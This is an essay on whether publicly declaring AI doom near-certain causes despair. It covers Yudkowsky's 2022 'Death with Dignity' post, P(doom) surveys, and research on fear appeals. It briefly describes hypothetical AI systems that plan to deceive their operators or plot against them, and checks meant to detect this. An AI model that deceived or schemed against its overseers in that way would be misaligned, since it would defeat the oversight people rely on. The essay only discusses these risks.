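# The costs of publicly declaring AI doom near-certain

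## The claim of near-certain doom and the 2022 "death with dignity" post

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers, or humanity as a whole, intend. People who work on it worry that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could have goals that nobody meant to give it and kill everyone or take permanent control of the world. They disagree widely about how likely this is. A few say publicly that it will almost certainly happen. Critics, many of whom also take the danger seriously, think that saying so does harm whether or not it is true.

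The most prominent people making the claim are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, describes MIRI as a Berkeley nonprofit that has worked for years on getting advanced AI to do what its makers want. Yudkowsky cofounded it, and Soares left Google in 2014 to join and is now its president. In 2025 they published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They and the people who publicly agree with them are the pessimists in this dispute, who think AI will very probably (about 90% or more) kill or permanently disempower humanity. The moderates take that possibility seriously, and many spend their careers on it, but they think it is far from certain. Opponents tend to call both groups "doomers", a loose and often hostile label.

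The critics say the message that doom is nearly certain leaves people who believe it in despair, drives capable researchers out of the field or keeps the ones with doubts quiet, and makes research that might help look like a waste of time. They also say it makes policymakers and the public lose trust in those who spread it, and perhaps in everyone else who worries about AI. Some add that the warnings could increase the danger, for instance by pushing frightened people into desperate acts. The pessimists reply that people should say what they believe, and that sounding the alarm has drawn attention that caution never did.

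### What a P(doom) measures

A person's P(doom) is the probability they state for an AI catastrophe of this kind. These numbers are less precise than they look, because people attach them to different events. In February 2026, before a summit on existential risk, a group of leaders and prominent thinkers in the field answered a survey about the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. In a 2024 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, a much broader group, the median probability of "extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction" was 5% (9% among those who had thought about the matter a lot). A journalist recalled in September 2025 that Yudkowsky, at their first meeting, had put the chance of AI killing the journalist at 99.5%.

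Some of the gap between 5% and 25% surely comes from differences in who answered and what question they were asked, but no plausible rewording of the question would explain the gap between 25% and 99.5%.

The moderates are also worried. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, is about as alarmed as a moderate can be. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano argued in a podcast interview that November that, unless development slows, there is a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Christiano wants the AI companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, and he thinks no single current approach to alignment has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. Mowshowitz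 (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano puts the overall chance of disaster at 50% if developers press ahead as fast as they can, which is horrifying but still far below 90%.

### A forecast and a warning

"We will almost certainly die" and "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" are different claims, though people often treat the second as a catchier version of the first.

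The first is an unconditional forecast. Whoever asserts it has considered what companies, governments and voters are likely to do, and expects them to fail. The second is a conditional warning about what would follow from building superintelligence, and it leaves open whether anybody will build it.

A little arithmetic shows how far apart the two can come. Leave aside catastrophes from weaker AI, and the unconditional probability is roughly a product:

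P(doom) ≈ P(someone builds it) × P(doom, given that someone builds it)

Two people who agree completely about the technology can have very different P(doom)s because they disagree about politics. In an invented example, both put the second factor at 95%, so both would sign the warning. One thinks the companies are bound to go ahead and puts the first factor, the chance that anyone ever builds the technology, at 98%. Her P(doom) is about 93%, which is near-certain doom. The other thinks governments may well step in and puts the first factor at only 40%. His P(doom) is 38%, which is a moderate's number.

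If governments ban superintelligence and everyone lives, the forecast was wrong (or at least unlucky), but the warning may have been right and may even have been the reason for the ban. The two claims also have different implications for what a listener should do. The warning implies that people shouldn't build superintelligence, while the forecast either implies no action or suggests that whatever people try won't be enough. So when critics complain about what near-certainty does to an audience, it matters a good deal which claim the audience heard.

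### The post of April 2022

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published a post on the forum LessWrong titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". It drew more than 540 comments, and a large part of the field heard mainly its forecast of near-certain doom. Critics have cited the post ever since as the clearest example of the message they object to.

In the post's opening summary, Yudkowsky writes that it is obvious by now that humanity will not solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard. Since "survival is unattainable", he argues, people should shift their efforts towards helping humanity die with slightly more dignity.

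He then dismisses the available hopes, beginning with his own institute. MIRI, he says, did not solve alignment and at least knows that it didn't. He calls Christiano's schemes incredibly complicated and says they have "no chance of working in real life" before DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, destroys the world. Yudkowsky spends longer on Chris Olah's work on transparency, the attempt to read what is going on inside a trained neural network. In the best case he imagines, Olah's methods let somebody at DeepMind issue a speculative warning that the current system might be planning to deceive its operators. Management asks what can be done, and nobody knows, because seeing that a system may be plotting doesn't tell you how to build one that won't. Management goes ahead because the evidence is uncertain and rival projects are close behind, and the troublesome signal soon disappears.

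In that story, the detection more or less works, but everyone dies anyway because of how managers behave under competition. Yudkowsky also rules out a political solution. If DeepMind and Anthropic both understood the danger and backed away, he writes, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. His forecast is fully unconditional because he considers the likely human choices one by one and expects all of them to end badly.

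He proposes dying with dignity as a goal because his forecast makes it hard to stay motivated. If the chance of survival is close enough to zero, doubling it only moves it "from 0% to 0%", and it becomes hard to care about the improvement. In his view, a species dies with more dignity if somebody noticed the danger, understood it and made a real effort to prevent it than if everyone ignored the signs. He measures dignity in humanity's log odds of survival (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), so real progress towards surviving counts however low the total chance stays. By that measure, the researchers he has just written off still deserve some credit. He says a world in which Olah had never existed would be worse, because then probably nobody would even try to look inside AI systems.

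Yudkowsky says the post's real subtext is that he might be wrong about something fundamental. If the situation turns out to be better than his model predicts, humanity's ability to take advantage of that will depend on how much serious work people have done by then. He allows that dying with enough dignity could "in principle" mean not dying at all, but immediately tells readers not to set their hearts on it. Readers who thought he was telling them to give up missed this passage, though he did expect them to die.

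The rest of the post answers questions from an imagined reader. Asked whether dying with dignity means accepting death and giving up the fight, he replies "Don't be ridiculous," because that wouldn't improve the odds. But he adds that he fought hardest when survival looked close to an even chance, partly burned himself out doing it, and is now taking some time off and trying a little less hard. He rejects the argument that readers should act as if some clever scheme will work because nothing else matters if it doesn't. He thinks such wishful plans do more harm than good. He also opposes running through the streets wailing, which would associate the belief with people who can't control themselves, and telling everyone that things are fine, because good people who lie destroy their ability to coordinate. Asked whether it is unwise to speak so plainly when some readers may panic, he answers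 that he has tried holding back for that reason and it hasn't particularly worked.

### Was it a joke?

The sixth question is whether all this is an April Fool's joke, which a reader on 1 April would have wondered from the start. Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!" but immediately qualifies this, calling the post a preview of what somebody might need to say later if matters really got that desperate. The imagined reader is relieved, then confused, and asks how to decide which of the two mental worlds to live in. Yudkowsky says to decide only by working out what is true. The reader would still prefer to be told. Yudkowsky replies that lots of very serious people think there is plenty of time, and he wishes the reader a happy and productive life in that world.

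The post isn't very ambiguous when read closely. Just before the sixth question, Yudkowsky writes that one should offer an easy line of retreat to people who might otherwise panic, and he then offers one by letting them treat the post as a joke. This only works if some readers conclude that he didn't mean it, and others were bound to wonder. People who saw only the title and the date had even less evidence of whether he was serious.

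Yudkowsky's earlier writing settles the question. On 11 November 2021, nearly five months before the post, MIRI published a discussion in which an anonymous participant asked him how he would reassign the field's researchers if he were dictator. He answered that he didn't know and that the situation looked incredibly grim. He said the best preparation for some unforeseen miracle was probably "Trying to die with more dignity on the mainline". The mainline was the course of events he thought most likely. He also said that Christiano's foundational ideas were all wrong, though Christiano was one of the few people trying to have any, and that Olah would get far too little done, far too late.

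The phrase recurred in the published conversations of that winter, and some of them use it seriously, almost as a technical scale. In a discussion of 29 November, Yudkowsky imagines a laboratory that trains its AI on simple tasks and reserves a harder set to check whether the AI starts plotting against its operators when it has more room to do so. Training on the reserve set, which spoils the check, is a way to die with less dignity. Running the check, getting a bad result and proceeding anyway is worse, and never having thought of a check is worse still. The April post gave a much more striking title to a mood that Yudkowsky had already expressed several times.

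### The clarification and the staff survey

The post confused enough readers that MIRI's Rob Bensinger wrote a comment explaining which parts were serious. He first showed it to Yudkowsky and Soares, who endorsed it, so it is the closest thing to an official interpretation.

Two parts were jokes, according to Bensinger: the title and the answer to the sixth question. The title was funny because a high P(doom) isn't a strategy, and neither is a way of framing one's feelings. The answer was a joke because it half-pretended that everything before it was one. The "0%" was Yudkowsky's colloquial manner and not a literal probability. Everything else was Yudkowsky's honest view, together with an attitude that he found motivating and that he suggested to others who shared his pessimism. (One reader replied that if there were jokes in the post about which parts were jokes, nobody should be surprised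 that people got confused. That seems fair.)

Bensinger then went through the possible meanings of the title and marked each true or false. He said it was true that a plurality of MIRI's research leadership, weighted by who makes the decisions, thought humanity's chances were very low and would act accordingly. He marked as false the claims that MIRI had given up on reducing the risk, that it would refuse to become more hopeful if things improved, and that staff had to think in terms of death with dignity. MIRI did not dictate its researchers' probabilities or how they stayed motivated. Elsewhere in the thread, he explained that Yudkowsky used "miracle" to mean a surprise that breaks one's model in a good direction, which needn't have a negligible probability. He also listed work he would recommend, including new attempts at the alignment problem.

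The pessimism of MIRI's leaders was not new either. Bensinger pointed to a 2014 newspaper paraphrase of Soares, which gave only a 5% chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. Soares later raised his estimate of success to double digits after a conference in Puerto Rico, where the spirit of cooperation impressed him. He lowered it again when the politics soured and he decided that some of the key people were less capable than they had seemed. Bensinger guessed that by 2022 Soares and Yudkowsky had moved from "really quite gloomy" to "even gloomier", had become less sure what to do about it, and had come to put more weight on candid conversation.

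Bensinger also denied that everyone on the research team put humanity's chances below 5%, and he had a little data to support this. In May 2021 he had sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 had answered. The five who gave MIRI as their affiliation answered the second question with 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

These five numbers tend to be cited as MIRI's P(doom), but Bensinger's second question covered more than extinction. He asked for the chance that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted or intended. Read literally, that includes both extinction and a pleasant future that fell far short of a magnificent one, and one respondent complained about this. At least one of the MIRI respondents did have death in mind. The person who answered 96% wrote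 of deployers who would have expected "something other than instant death".

The first question, which has had less attention, was about the same measure of loss, but as a result of too little technical safety research. Bensinger asked people to compare the real world with one that made a huge civilisational effort at such research. The same five people's answers ranged from 26% to 98%. The person who answered 26% had given 66% on the other question, and explained that somebody might solve alignment but the company building the AI might apply the solution badly, that competition might make safety too expensive, or that the problem might have no solution.

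Bensinger contacted about 17 people who worked at MIRI, but only five replied and gave their affiliation, and he warned that the sample could be skewed in either direction. The answers are anonymous, and Yudkowsky's or Soares's could be among them. Still, three of the five are clearly below 90%, even on a question broader than extinction, which is enough to refute the idea that near-certainty was a condition of working there. In the whole group of 44, the published spreadsheet shows that five people gave 90% or more on the second question, and the median was 30%. Another survey of AI risk researchers from about the same time found a median of only 10% for an existential catastrophe due to AI, although that question should have drawn higher answers because it did not restrict the cause. None of these figures deserves much trust to within ten points, but both surveys suggest that the pessimists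 were a small minority among people who worked on the problem.

### Where the pessimists stand in late 2026

Four years on, Soares mostly speaks in conditionals. In a conversation with Yascha Mounk for Persuasion soon after the book came out, he began explaining its title by saying he means what happens if anyone builds artificial superintelligence. The book argues, as Gioino summarises it, that such an AI would almost certainly end human life if it were built with today's methods.

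Soares went further in an interview with the Brazilian magazine Exame, *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), conducted in August and published in September. The headline, "If I am right, there will be no survivors", is also conditional. Soares asks people to read the book's title the way they would read "if our bus goes over that cliff, we will die". He allows that a tree on the cliff face might catch the bus, but says it is still common sense to stop the bus before arguing about the exact probabilities. He also points out that the title's first word is "if", and that nobody has to build the thing. The interview ran in Portuguese, so his English wording may have differed, but his point is clear enough. It is milder than the title because it allows that people might survive even if someone does build it.

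A month later, Soares gave a forecast in a podcast interview with Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*. The interview appeared on 21 October, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity*. Soares said he had paid nothing into his retirement account for ten years. Thompson asked whether he saw more than a 50% chance that humans wouldn't be around in another ten. Soares answered, "More than 50% that we don't have a decade at this point," as Gioino quotes him. He also said of the catastrophe, "I don't think it's inevitable."

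Thompson supplied the 50% figure, and Soares agreed that his own was higher without saying how much higher. It also covers only ten years, and his probability for all time could be a good deal higher. Taken at face value, though, "more than half within a decade, and not inevitable" is weaker than the 2022 post's claim that survival was unattainable, and does not by itself reach the 90% that marks near-certain doom. Soares and Christiano disagree about what happens once superintelligence exists, even though Soares's figure sounds close to Christiano's 50%. Christiano gives even odds for a headlong rush, while Soares is sure of the result. In the same interview, Soares compared his confidence to that of someone playing chess against the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen, who can be sure of losing but less sure which piece will deliver the mate.

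The 2026 evidence for Yudkowsky's view is thinner and second-hand. *Four Thinkers, One Question* (Stellar Moments, 2026), a write-up of a debate from that January, summarizes his position rather than quoting him. It reports that he still holds that if anyone builds a black-box superintelligence (one whose inner workings its makers can't read), everyone dies. This claim is again conditional, so it doesn't show how likely he thinks it is that people will stop in time.

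So the public message has moved from the forecast towards the warning, as MIRI has moved from technical research towards policy. It is harder to tell whether private beliefs have moved, because someone who thinks doom is 95% likely and someone who thinks it is 60% likely can both sincerely say "if anyone builds it, everyone dies". Soares still expresses an attitude very close to "death with dignity", though without the phrase. In the October interview he brought up a C. S. Lewis essay about living under the threat of the atomic bomb, in which people are playing tennis rather than cowering when the bomb comes. Soares would have them "lobbying our governments for nuclear nonproliferation treaties".

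### Separating near-certainty from alarm

If someone reads Yudkowsky's post, loses heart and drops out of the field, the cause may be something other than his near-certainty. The reader may have been discouraged by learning for the first time that serious people fear extinction, by the word "death" in the title, by the post's contempt for colleagues' research, or by Yudkowsky's standing. A moderate who gave the same catastrophe a 40% chance might have had the same effect.

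To blame the stated certainty, critics need a comparison with an equally alarming but less certain message. Ideally, the same speaker would describe the same catastrophe, with the same timeline and recommendation, to two similar audiences, and would change only the probability, from 95% to, say, 40%. If the audience that hears 95% despairs, quits or stops listening more than the other, the certainty is responsible. If both react alike, the critics' objection applies to alarm about AI in general, and Christiano's interview should worry them as much as anything from MIRI.

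A second comparison would keep the alarm at its highest and vary only the form of the claim. One audience would read "we will almost certainly die" and the other "we will almost certainly die if anyone builds this." Psychologists use the term fear appeal for a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat. They distinguish the threat from efficacy, the belief that an action would work and that one is able to take it. The two sentences describe equally terrible threats, but only the second leaves open an action that could prevent the deaths. If the harm comes from lost efficacy, the 2022 post should do far more harm than the 2025 book, even though the same person wrote the post and co-wrote the book, and believes both.

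## Whether the message causes despair

According to critics who blame the forecast for despair, someone hears that AI will almost certainly kill everyone, believes it, and sees nothing that would help, or at least nothing a person like them could do. They then become anxious or depressed, or give up on the problem and perhaps on their own long-term plans.

People who hear that AI doom is near-certain may not despair. Many don't believe the forecast. *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, a study of attitudes in the United States, found that most people disagree that AI will take over the world and take a more hopeful view. Some people who do believe the forecast respond by working on the problem. Others accept it the way most people accept that they will die one day, and carry on with their ordinary lives.

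In the same study, participants who were less lonely, less neurotic and socially healthier tended to have a more favourable view of AI's effect on the world. Unhappy people may therefore be more inclined to believe in doom, so a survey finding that believers were more miserable than everyone else wouldn't by itself show that the belief had made them miserable.

### LeCun, Chollet and the Discord messages

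Two well-known AI researchers have accused people who predict AI doom of causing despair. In The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, calls the people who spread these predictions "apocalyptic cults". He says they convince others that catastrophe is inevitable and has no solution, and that those people become depressed and wait for the end instead of looking for a way out. François Chollet, then at Google, says he sometimes hears from people so sure AI will kill them within 10 to 20 years that they have stopped saving for retirement and making other long-term plans.

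Both men were reacting to messages from the Discord server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. An X user called Angantýr had collected and posted the messages. Members wrote of "months of grief" and six months of panic "to save my family". One had trouble sleeping, eating and focusing, and another felt very anxious and close to depressed.

These people were plainly suffering, but it's less clear that they had given up, since they had joined a campaign. Angantýr also chose which messages to quote, and he acknowledged that the "doomer memes" did not affect everyone in the group in the same way. None of the quoted writers gives a probability, so they could have been terrified by a 30% chance of losing their families, as most people would be.

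LeCun objects to the belief that no solution exists, not to fear itself. He says fear can focus people's energy on finding solutions, and that nobody should dismiss a risk merely because it is frightening. He also says that some alarmed people turn to politics, that rich and terrified donors fund them well, and that they have a major influence on regulators. He thinks this influence is bad and wants to oppose it, but by his own account the same message that makes some people passive moves others to act.

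Chollet's retirement example poses a different problem for the critics, because he also hears it from optimists, who don't save because they expect to be living in an AI-made paradise in 10 to 20 years. Both groups believe ordinary life will end soon, and near-certain doom is only one version of that belief. People can also stop saving without being in despair. Soares has stopped, and he spends his time urging governments to act. But someone who stops saving at 35 because of a forecast that turns out to be wrong will be poor at 70, whether or not they felt despair.

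### How readers took "death with dignity"

The comments on the 2022 post show more directly how people react to near-certain doom, because the commenters had just been told that survival was unattainable. The best-known objection, from a user called AI_WAIFU, began "Fuck. That. Noise." AI_WAIFU did not dispute Yudkowsky's odds, but said that whatever they were, adopting the goal of helping humanity die with dignity was emotionally "tantamount to giving up". AI_WAIFU argued that people fight hardest for things they want, and could not imagine fighting nearly as hard for dignity as for a glorious future.

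Another reader suggested replacing every "dignity" in the post with "heroism", which they expected to have a better effect. The forecast would have been just as bleak. So two of the clearer complaints about the post's effect on motivation are about its framing rather than Yudkowsky's probability.

Other readers felt awful. One wrote that the post had "literally brought me to tears" and asked whether anyone could offer guidance on living with the idea that humanity is doomed. This reader estimated that the idea hurts 10% to 40% of AI researchers pretty badly, but acknowledged that this was a guess. Another felt they were "going crazy" watching the post collect upvotes, because they couldn't see how it would make anyone happier or more productive.

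Somebody answered that second reader by saying that the post had done exactly that for them. Together with a report on an unsolved alignment problem, it had persuaded them that nobody knew what to do and that they couldn't leave the matter to the experts, so they had finally decided to work on alignment themselves. Another commenter found the post "really sane and healthy", because it freed people from having to pretend that their plans would work. It was like falling out of an illusion and noticing one's feet on the ground, and the ground was a more joyful place to live. (A reply said that this last part didn't ring true. The next reply said that it did, although there had been periods of the writer's life when it would have been false.)

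One commenter said that the prospect of dying soon, along with family, friends and any future children, was more motivating than a well-paid job, and might be enough to turn an easily distracted mind towards preventing a catastrophe. The exception would be if the probability of success were literally 0%, "in which case I'll probably go into art or something". Yudkowsky didn't mean his own "0%" literally, but a reader who took it that way would have had a good reason to stop working on the problem.

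Bensinger said he loved both the post and AI_WAIFU's comment, and saw them as strategies that suit different people. He thought someone who adopts AI_WAIFU's attitude may lose sight of reality, while someone who tries to die with dignity may lose motivation. He advised people to try several framings and keep whichever worked for them. Although he worked at MIRI, he said he would not recommend the "death with dignity" framing to everyone doing good work on humanity's long-term future, because he expected people's minds to work very differently.

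That seems right, but it's advice about what to do after hearing the forecast. A speaker addressing thousands of people can't pick a framing for each of them. We also can't tell from the comments what share of readers the post steadied and what share it drove to despair. People who enjoy arguing on LessWrong aren't a typical sample of readers, and someone who became depressed after reading the post was less likely to comment.

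### The survey of people who work on catastrophic risks

A survey provides some data on mental health in the field, but the data have serious problems. Spencer Greenberg, whose team ran the survey, discussed it with the host Luisa Rodriguez in a podcast recorded in June 2026 by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that encourages people to build careers around the world's biggest problems. Greenberg founded Clearer Thinking, which publishes psychological tools for self-improvement.

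Clearer Thinking recruited respondents for an anonymous survey of 5 to 15 minutes through an open invitation on the Effective Altruism Forum. The invitation was for people who worked, or had worked, on AI safety and existential risk, as well as climate change, animal welfare, global health and other causes. Clearer Thinking told readers that the survey was about psychological challenges, which would tend to attract people who had them.

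Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, because some questions were optional and some people dropped out. Rodriguez (2026) gives the total as about 80 in her written summary. Most were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. Greenberg's team asked respondents whether their work caused them psychological difficulties, what kind and how large these were, and what had helped.

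The median respondent ticked six problems on the list. The most common was difficulty switching off from work, at 68%, followed by imposter syndrome at 60%, burnout at 59%, guilt at 56% and anxiety or worry at 54%. Only 29% reported hopelessness or depression, which were a single item on the list, and 22% chose fear of death, their own or other people's. Very few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder. But 52% said that their difficulties at least moderately hurt their effectiveness, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

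The 29% who felt hopeless or depressed is the figure closest to despair, but it's unreliable. It represents between 17 and 32 people, depending on how many answered the question. Even if 80 respondents had been a random sample, which they weren't, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way. The share who felt hopeless about the future must be lower, since the 29% also includes people who felt depressed. Some of them worked on factory farming and may not have been thinking about AI.

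The order of the complaints is more interesting than any one percentage. These respondents mostly struggled to stop working and felt guilty when they did. One wrote that "no amount of work registers as enough". People who think nothing can help should find it easy to stop, so these complaints fit alarm better than despair. They are what you would expect from people who believe their efforts matter a great deal, perhaps too much.

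Some respondents also said their anxiety fell once they started doing something about the problem, even something small. A couple complained that the survey had no option to say the work had improved their mental health. One of them had suffered badly from hopelessness, which largely resolved after they started the work. Greenberg finds this plausible because it resembles behavioural activation, an effective treatment for depression in which patients resume activities they used to value without waiting until they feel like it, and usually enjoy them more than they predicted.

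### A comparison with academia

When people discussed these results online, a commenter from outside the field asked whether AI safety was unusually hard on people. The commenter used GPT to find comparable figures for early-career academics from several sources, including surveys by the journal *Nature* of 6,320 PhD students and 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, and a meta-analysis covering 15,626 PhD students.

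| Problem | Greenberg's survey | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 26.5% and 24% with symptoms of depression, in two studies |
| Anxiety | 54% | 39.3% and 17% with symptoms, in two studies |
| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 42% with frequent imposter thoughts |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% | 24% severely or very severely lonely, during the pandemic |
| Considered cutting back or leaving | 45% | 51% considered leaving over work-related mental health |

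The commenter suspected that people in AI safety prefer the romantic explanation that they suffer because the fate of the world depends on them. A duller explanation is that they are ambitious young people who work long hours in insecure jobs and compete fiercely for status, and that graduate students have the same troubles without believing the world depends on them.

A second commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the comparison. Academia is notorious for poor mental health, low pay and too many applicants for its jobs, while AI safety has plenty of money. If people in AI safety are about as anxious and lonely without those pressures, something else must be causing it, and existential risk is an obvious possibility. The first commenter replied that much of the field lives on short fellowships and temporary grants, often of three to five months, so it shares more of academia's job insecurity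 than its funding suggests.

The reply weakens the second commenter's argument, but the numbers can't settle the matter. People tick "anxiety or worry" on a list of difficulties much more readily than they report enough symptoms to meet a clinical threshold, so the 54% and the 17% don't measure the same thing. The 29% and the 26.5% aren't comparable either, and their closeness may be a coincidence. The academics also worry about AI, and some may have read Yudkowsky.

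More importantly, neither set of figures separates people by what they had heard or believed about doom. Greenberg describes no question about respondents' P(doom), though one would be easy to add. If respondents who put it at 90% were much more hopeless than those at 30% who did similar jobs for similar pay, the critics would have some evidence that near-certainty matters. They would still have to address the possibility that people who are already gloomy give higher estimates.

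### What therapists see

Rodriguez also spoke to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks. They described patients who live in a constant low-grade state of emergency and compulsively check the news. Some feel increasingly hopeless, powerless and even nihilistic as they discover that the problem is harder than they had thought. This last group resembles the people the critics are worried about, but these patients lose hope by learning more about the problem, which a researcher could do without ever hearing a pessimist.

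A psychotherapist who works with people in AI safety has published short portraits of clients, with details changed to hide their identities. Alex is an engineer at a company trying to slow ageing. He expects human-level AI either to destroy humanity or to create a utopia in which it cures ageing anyway, so he decides his job is meaningless and quits. He wonders whether he should bother to invest, exercise or floss. Bella, who was already anxious, learns that nobody knows for sure how to align human-level AI. She feels she can do nothing about it and cannot tell whether she has one year left or five. Her own therapist treats the fear as irrational, which makes it worse.

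Neither Alex nor Bella thinks doom is near-certain. Alex imagines two futures, one of them wonderful, and gives up on his work because of both. Bella is troubled by not knowing what will happen, and the psychotherapist says that uncertainty about the future can cause anxiety and depression. It is therefore hard to assume that a moderate's message is gentler, since a listener told "maybe a third, maybe soon, nobody knows" has a lot to worry about. These clinical observations of people who sought help can show that a certain kind of suffering exists, but not how common it is or which message caused it.

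### What fear does when there is something to do

Psychologists have studied frightening messages for decades, mostly in public health. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, a trial of interactive stories meant to discourage excessive drinking, describes one of the most widely used theories, the extended parallel process model. In this model, a threatening message arouses fear, and the person wants the fear to stop. They can control the danger, for example by getting a vaccine, or they can control only the fear, for example by resisting the message or refusing to think about it.

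Which of these happens depends on efficacy, meaning people's belief that they can protect themselves. According to *Misinformation lingers in memory*, an early meta-analysis by Witte and Allen found that fear appeals can change behaviour, at least as long as people have this belief.

Applied to AI, the theory favours the conditional warning over the unconditional forecast because the warning offers a solution. If the warning is right, never building superintelligence would certainly prevent the disaster. But listeners also need to believe they can help bring that about. An ordinary listener can't stop a company from building superintelligence, so they have to believe that letters to politicians and marches can together make a difference.

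The theory doesn't quite predict the despair that critics describe, though. People who control their fear by resisting the message are not in despair. They are more likely to dismiss the speaker as a crank, which would damage the pessimists' credibility but protect the listeners' mental health.

The broadest evidence on fear appeals is also more favourable than their reputation suggests. *Appealing to Fear* (2015), by Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, combined experiments to test how such messages affect attitudes, intentions and behaviour. It covered 127 articles, with 248 independent samples and over 27,000 people, from experiments run between 1962 and 2014, according to the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015). It found that fear appeals were effective. Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, said there were very few circumstances in which they failed and "no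 identifiable circumstances under which they backfire".

Not everyone accepts this. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a decades-long dispute in which opponents argue that frightening people triggers defensive reactions and works only in very rare cases. *Misinformation lingers in memory* mentions an experiment by Nyhan and colleagues that appeared to backfire. Pictures of sick children, used to make the risks of not vaccinating more vivid, strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. One bad result among hundreds of samples doesn't overturn the average, but it makes "no identifiable circumstances" sound a little too confident.

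Effects on what people think also tend to be larger than effects on what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found generally favourable effects on outcomes such as attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated. It compared tetanus flipcharts with and without a fear appeal and found no difference in uptake.

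If every frightening message reliably made people give up, the meta-analysis should have found some sign of it. It didn't, which counts against the broadest version of the critics' claim. But this is little evidence about distress, because studies of this kind would count someone who got vaccinated as a success even if they had nightmares for a month. Health campaigners also usually have a remedy to offer. Fear appeals seem to work better when they recommend something people do once, like getting vaccinated, than something they must keep doing for a long time, as people trying to prevent an AI catastrophe must.

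### The climate experiment

Climate change is a closer parallel because the threat is global and no individual can remove it. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 ways of encouraging people to take climate change seriously, one of which aimed to induce negative emotions. They randomly assigned each of 59,440 participants in 63 countries to one of the 11 or to a control group that read a passage of literature. Participants then reported their beliefs about climate change, their support for climate policies, and whether they would share a piece of climate information on social media.

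Finally, participants could choose to do a tedious task to get trees planted. Each page showed numbers, and they had to pick out the ones with an even first digit and an odd second digit. For each completed page, up to eight, the researchers paid to have a tree planted.

Participants in the negative emotions group were 12.1% more willing to share than the control group (likely range 9.8% to 14.6%), clearly the largest effect on sharing of any approach. The largest effects on belief and policy support were much smaller and came from other approaches. Making climate change feel closer raised belief by 2.3%, and writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised policy support by 2.6%.

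No approach led participants to plant more trees than the passage of literature did, and four, including negative emotions, appeared to reduce planting. Those four also took the longest to complete, so participants may have run out of time or patience before they reached the number task. The result therefore doesn't necessarily show that gloom leads people to share a message but do less about the problem, much as critics of doom messages suspect. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time spent, in an analysis they treat as exploratory, some of the negative effects remained and five other approaches increased planting.

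The result is a reasonable warning against judging a message by how far it spreads, since a post with more than 540 comments may have moved nobody to act. But the result isn't evidence of despair. Vlasceanu and colleagues measured how many dull pages of number-sorting people would complete at the end of a survey, and someone can decline that task while feeling hopeful about the planet.

None of these experiments varied how certain a speaker claimed to be while keeping the threat and the recommended action the same, and none concerned AI extinction. *P(doom) versus AI optimism* does concern it, but exposed people to a popular chatbot rather than a pessimist's forecast. The case against near-certainty in particular therefore rests on an inference: people are discouraged when they lose their sense of efficacy, and a speaker who puts doom at 95% usually leaves them with less of it than one who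 says 40%. That is plausible, but a speaker who says 95% could also explain what would lower the number, and one who says 40% could leave listeners feeling that they can only wait.

### Living with the fear for years

Most experiments on fear last minutes or weeks, but people who believe in AI doom may live with the belief for decades. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, an essay from mid-2025, focuses on this prolonged fear. Its author, who joined the rationalist community around LessWrong in 2011, thinks that people worried about AI have had basically one strategy for about two decades: frighten others into donating, researching or frightening more people. In the essay's analogy, this makes sense if a house is on fire, but if it is slowly sinking into quicksand, fear exhausts the people inside without saving them, because nobody can stay in fight-or-flight mode for that long.

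The author says that the community once shared a hopeful picture of the future and has never replaced it. People now say that doom is almost certain and only dignity remains, that saving for retirement is pointless, and that having children may be unethical. The author also suggests that some of the terror comes from early emotional pain which people project onto a real problem. The author is unsure whether this is happening at all, and admits that someone confident in their view of AI would have good reason to ignore an idea so hard to disprove. The author proposes that if things feel much the same in 2028, with catastrophe always just around the corner, people should stop and seriously reconsider their focus on doom.

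A reply objected to the date. Most people the writer knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, so being alive and well in 2028 would tell them almost nothing. The writer agreed, however, that people need some faith in humanity and some idea of what a good future looks like. The objection is a good one about forecasting, but it doesn't answer the point about exhaustion, because people have even longer to be frightened if the danger won't arrive until 2035.

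Greenberg's advice on coping starts from the same observation. Fear prepares people for short bursts of drastic action, and someone who stays afraid all the time harms their health and does worse work. He compares them to an athlete who trains at full intensity every day and gets injured. He recommends real rest, a few trusted sources of news and no scrolling for more. A friend of his who fears flying checks the weather obsessively before every flight. The friend has flown many times and is still afraid, because he has only learned that flying is safe for people who check the weather. In a common exercise from cognitive behavioural therapy, the patient weighs the evidence for a worry. Greenberg would not use it on people worried about extinction, because they have usually weighed the evidence already and concluded that things really are bad. Bella's therapist seems to have made the mistake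 of using it with her.

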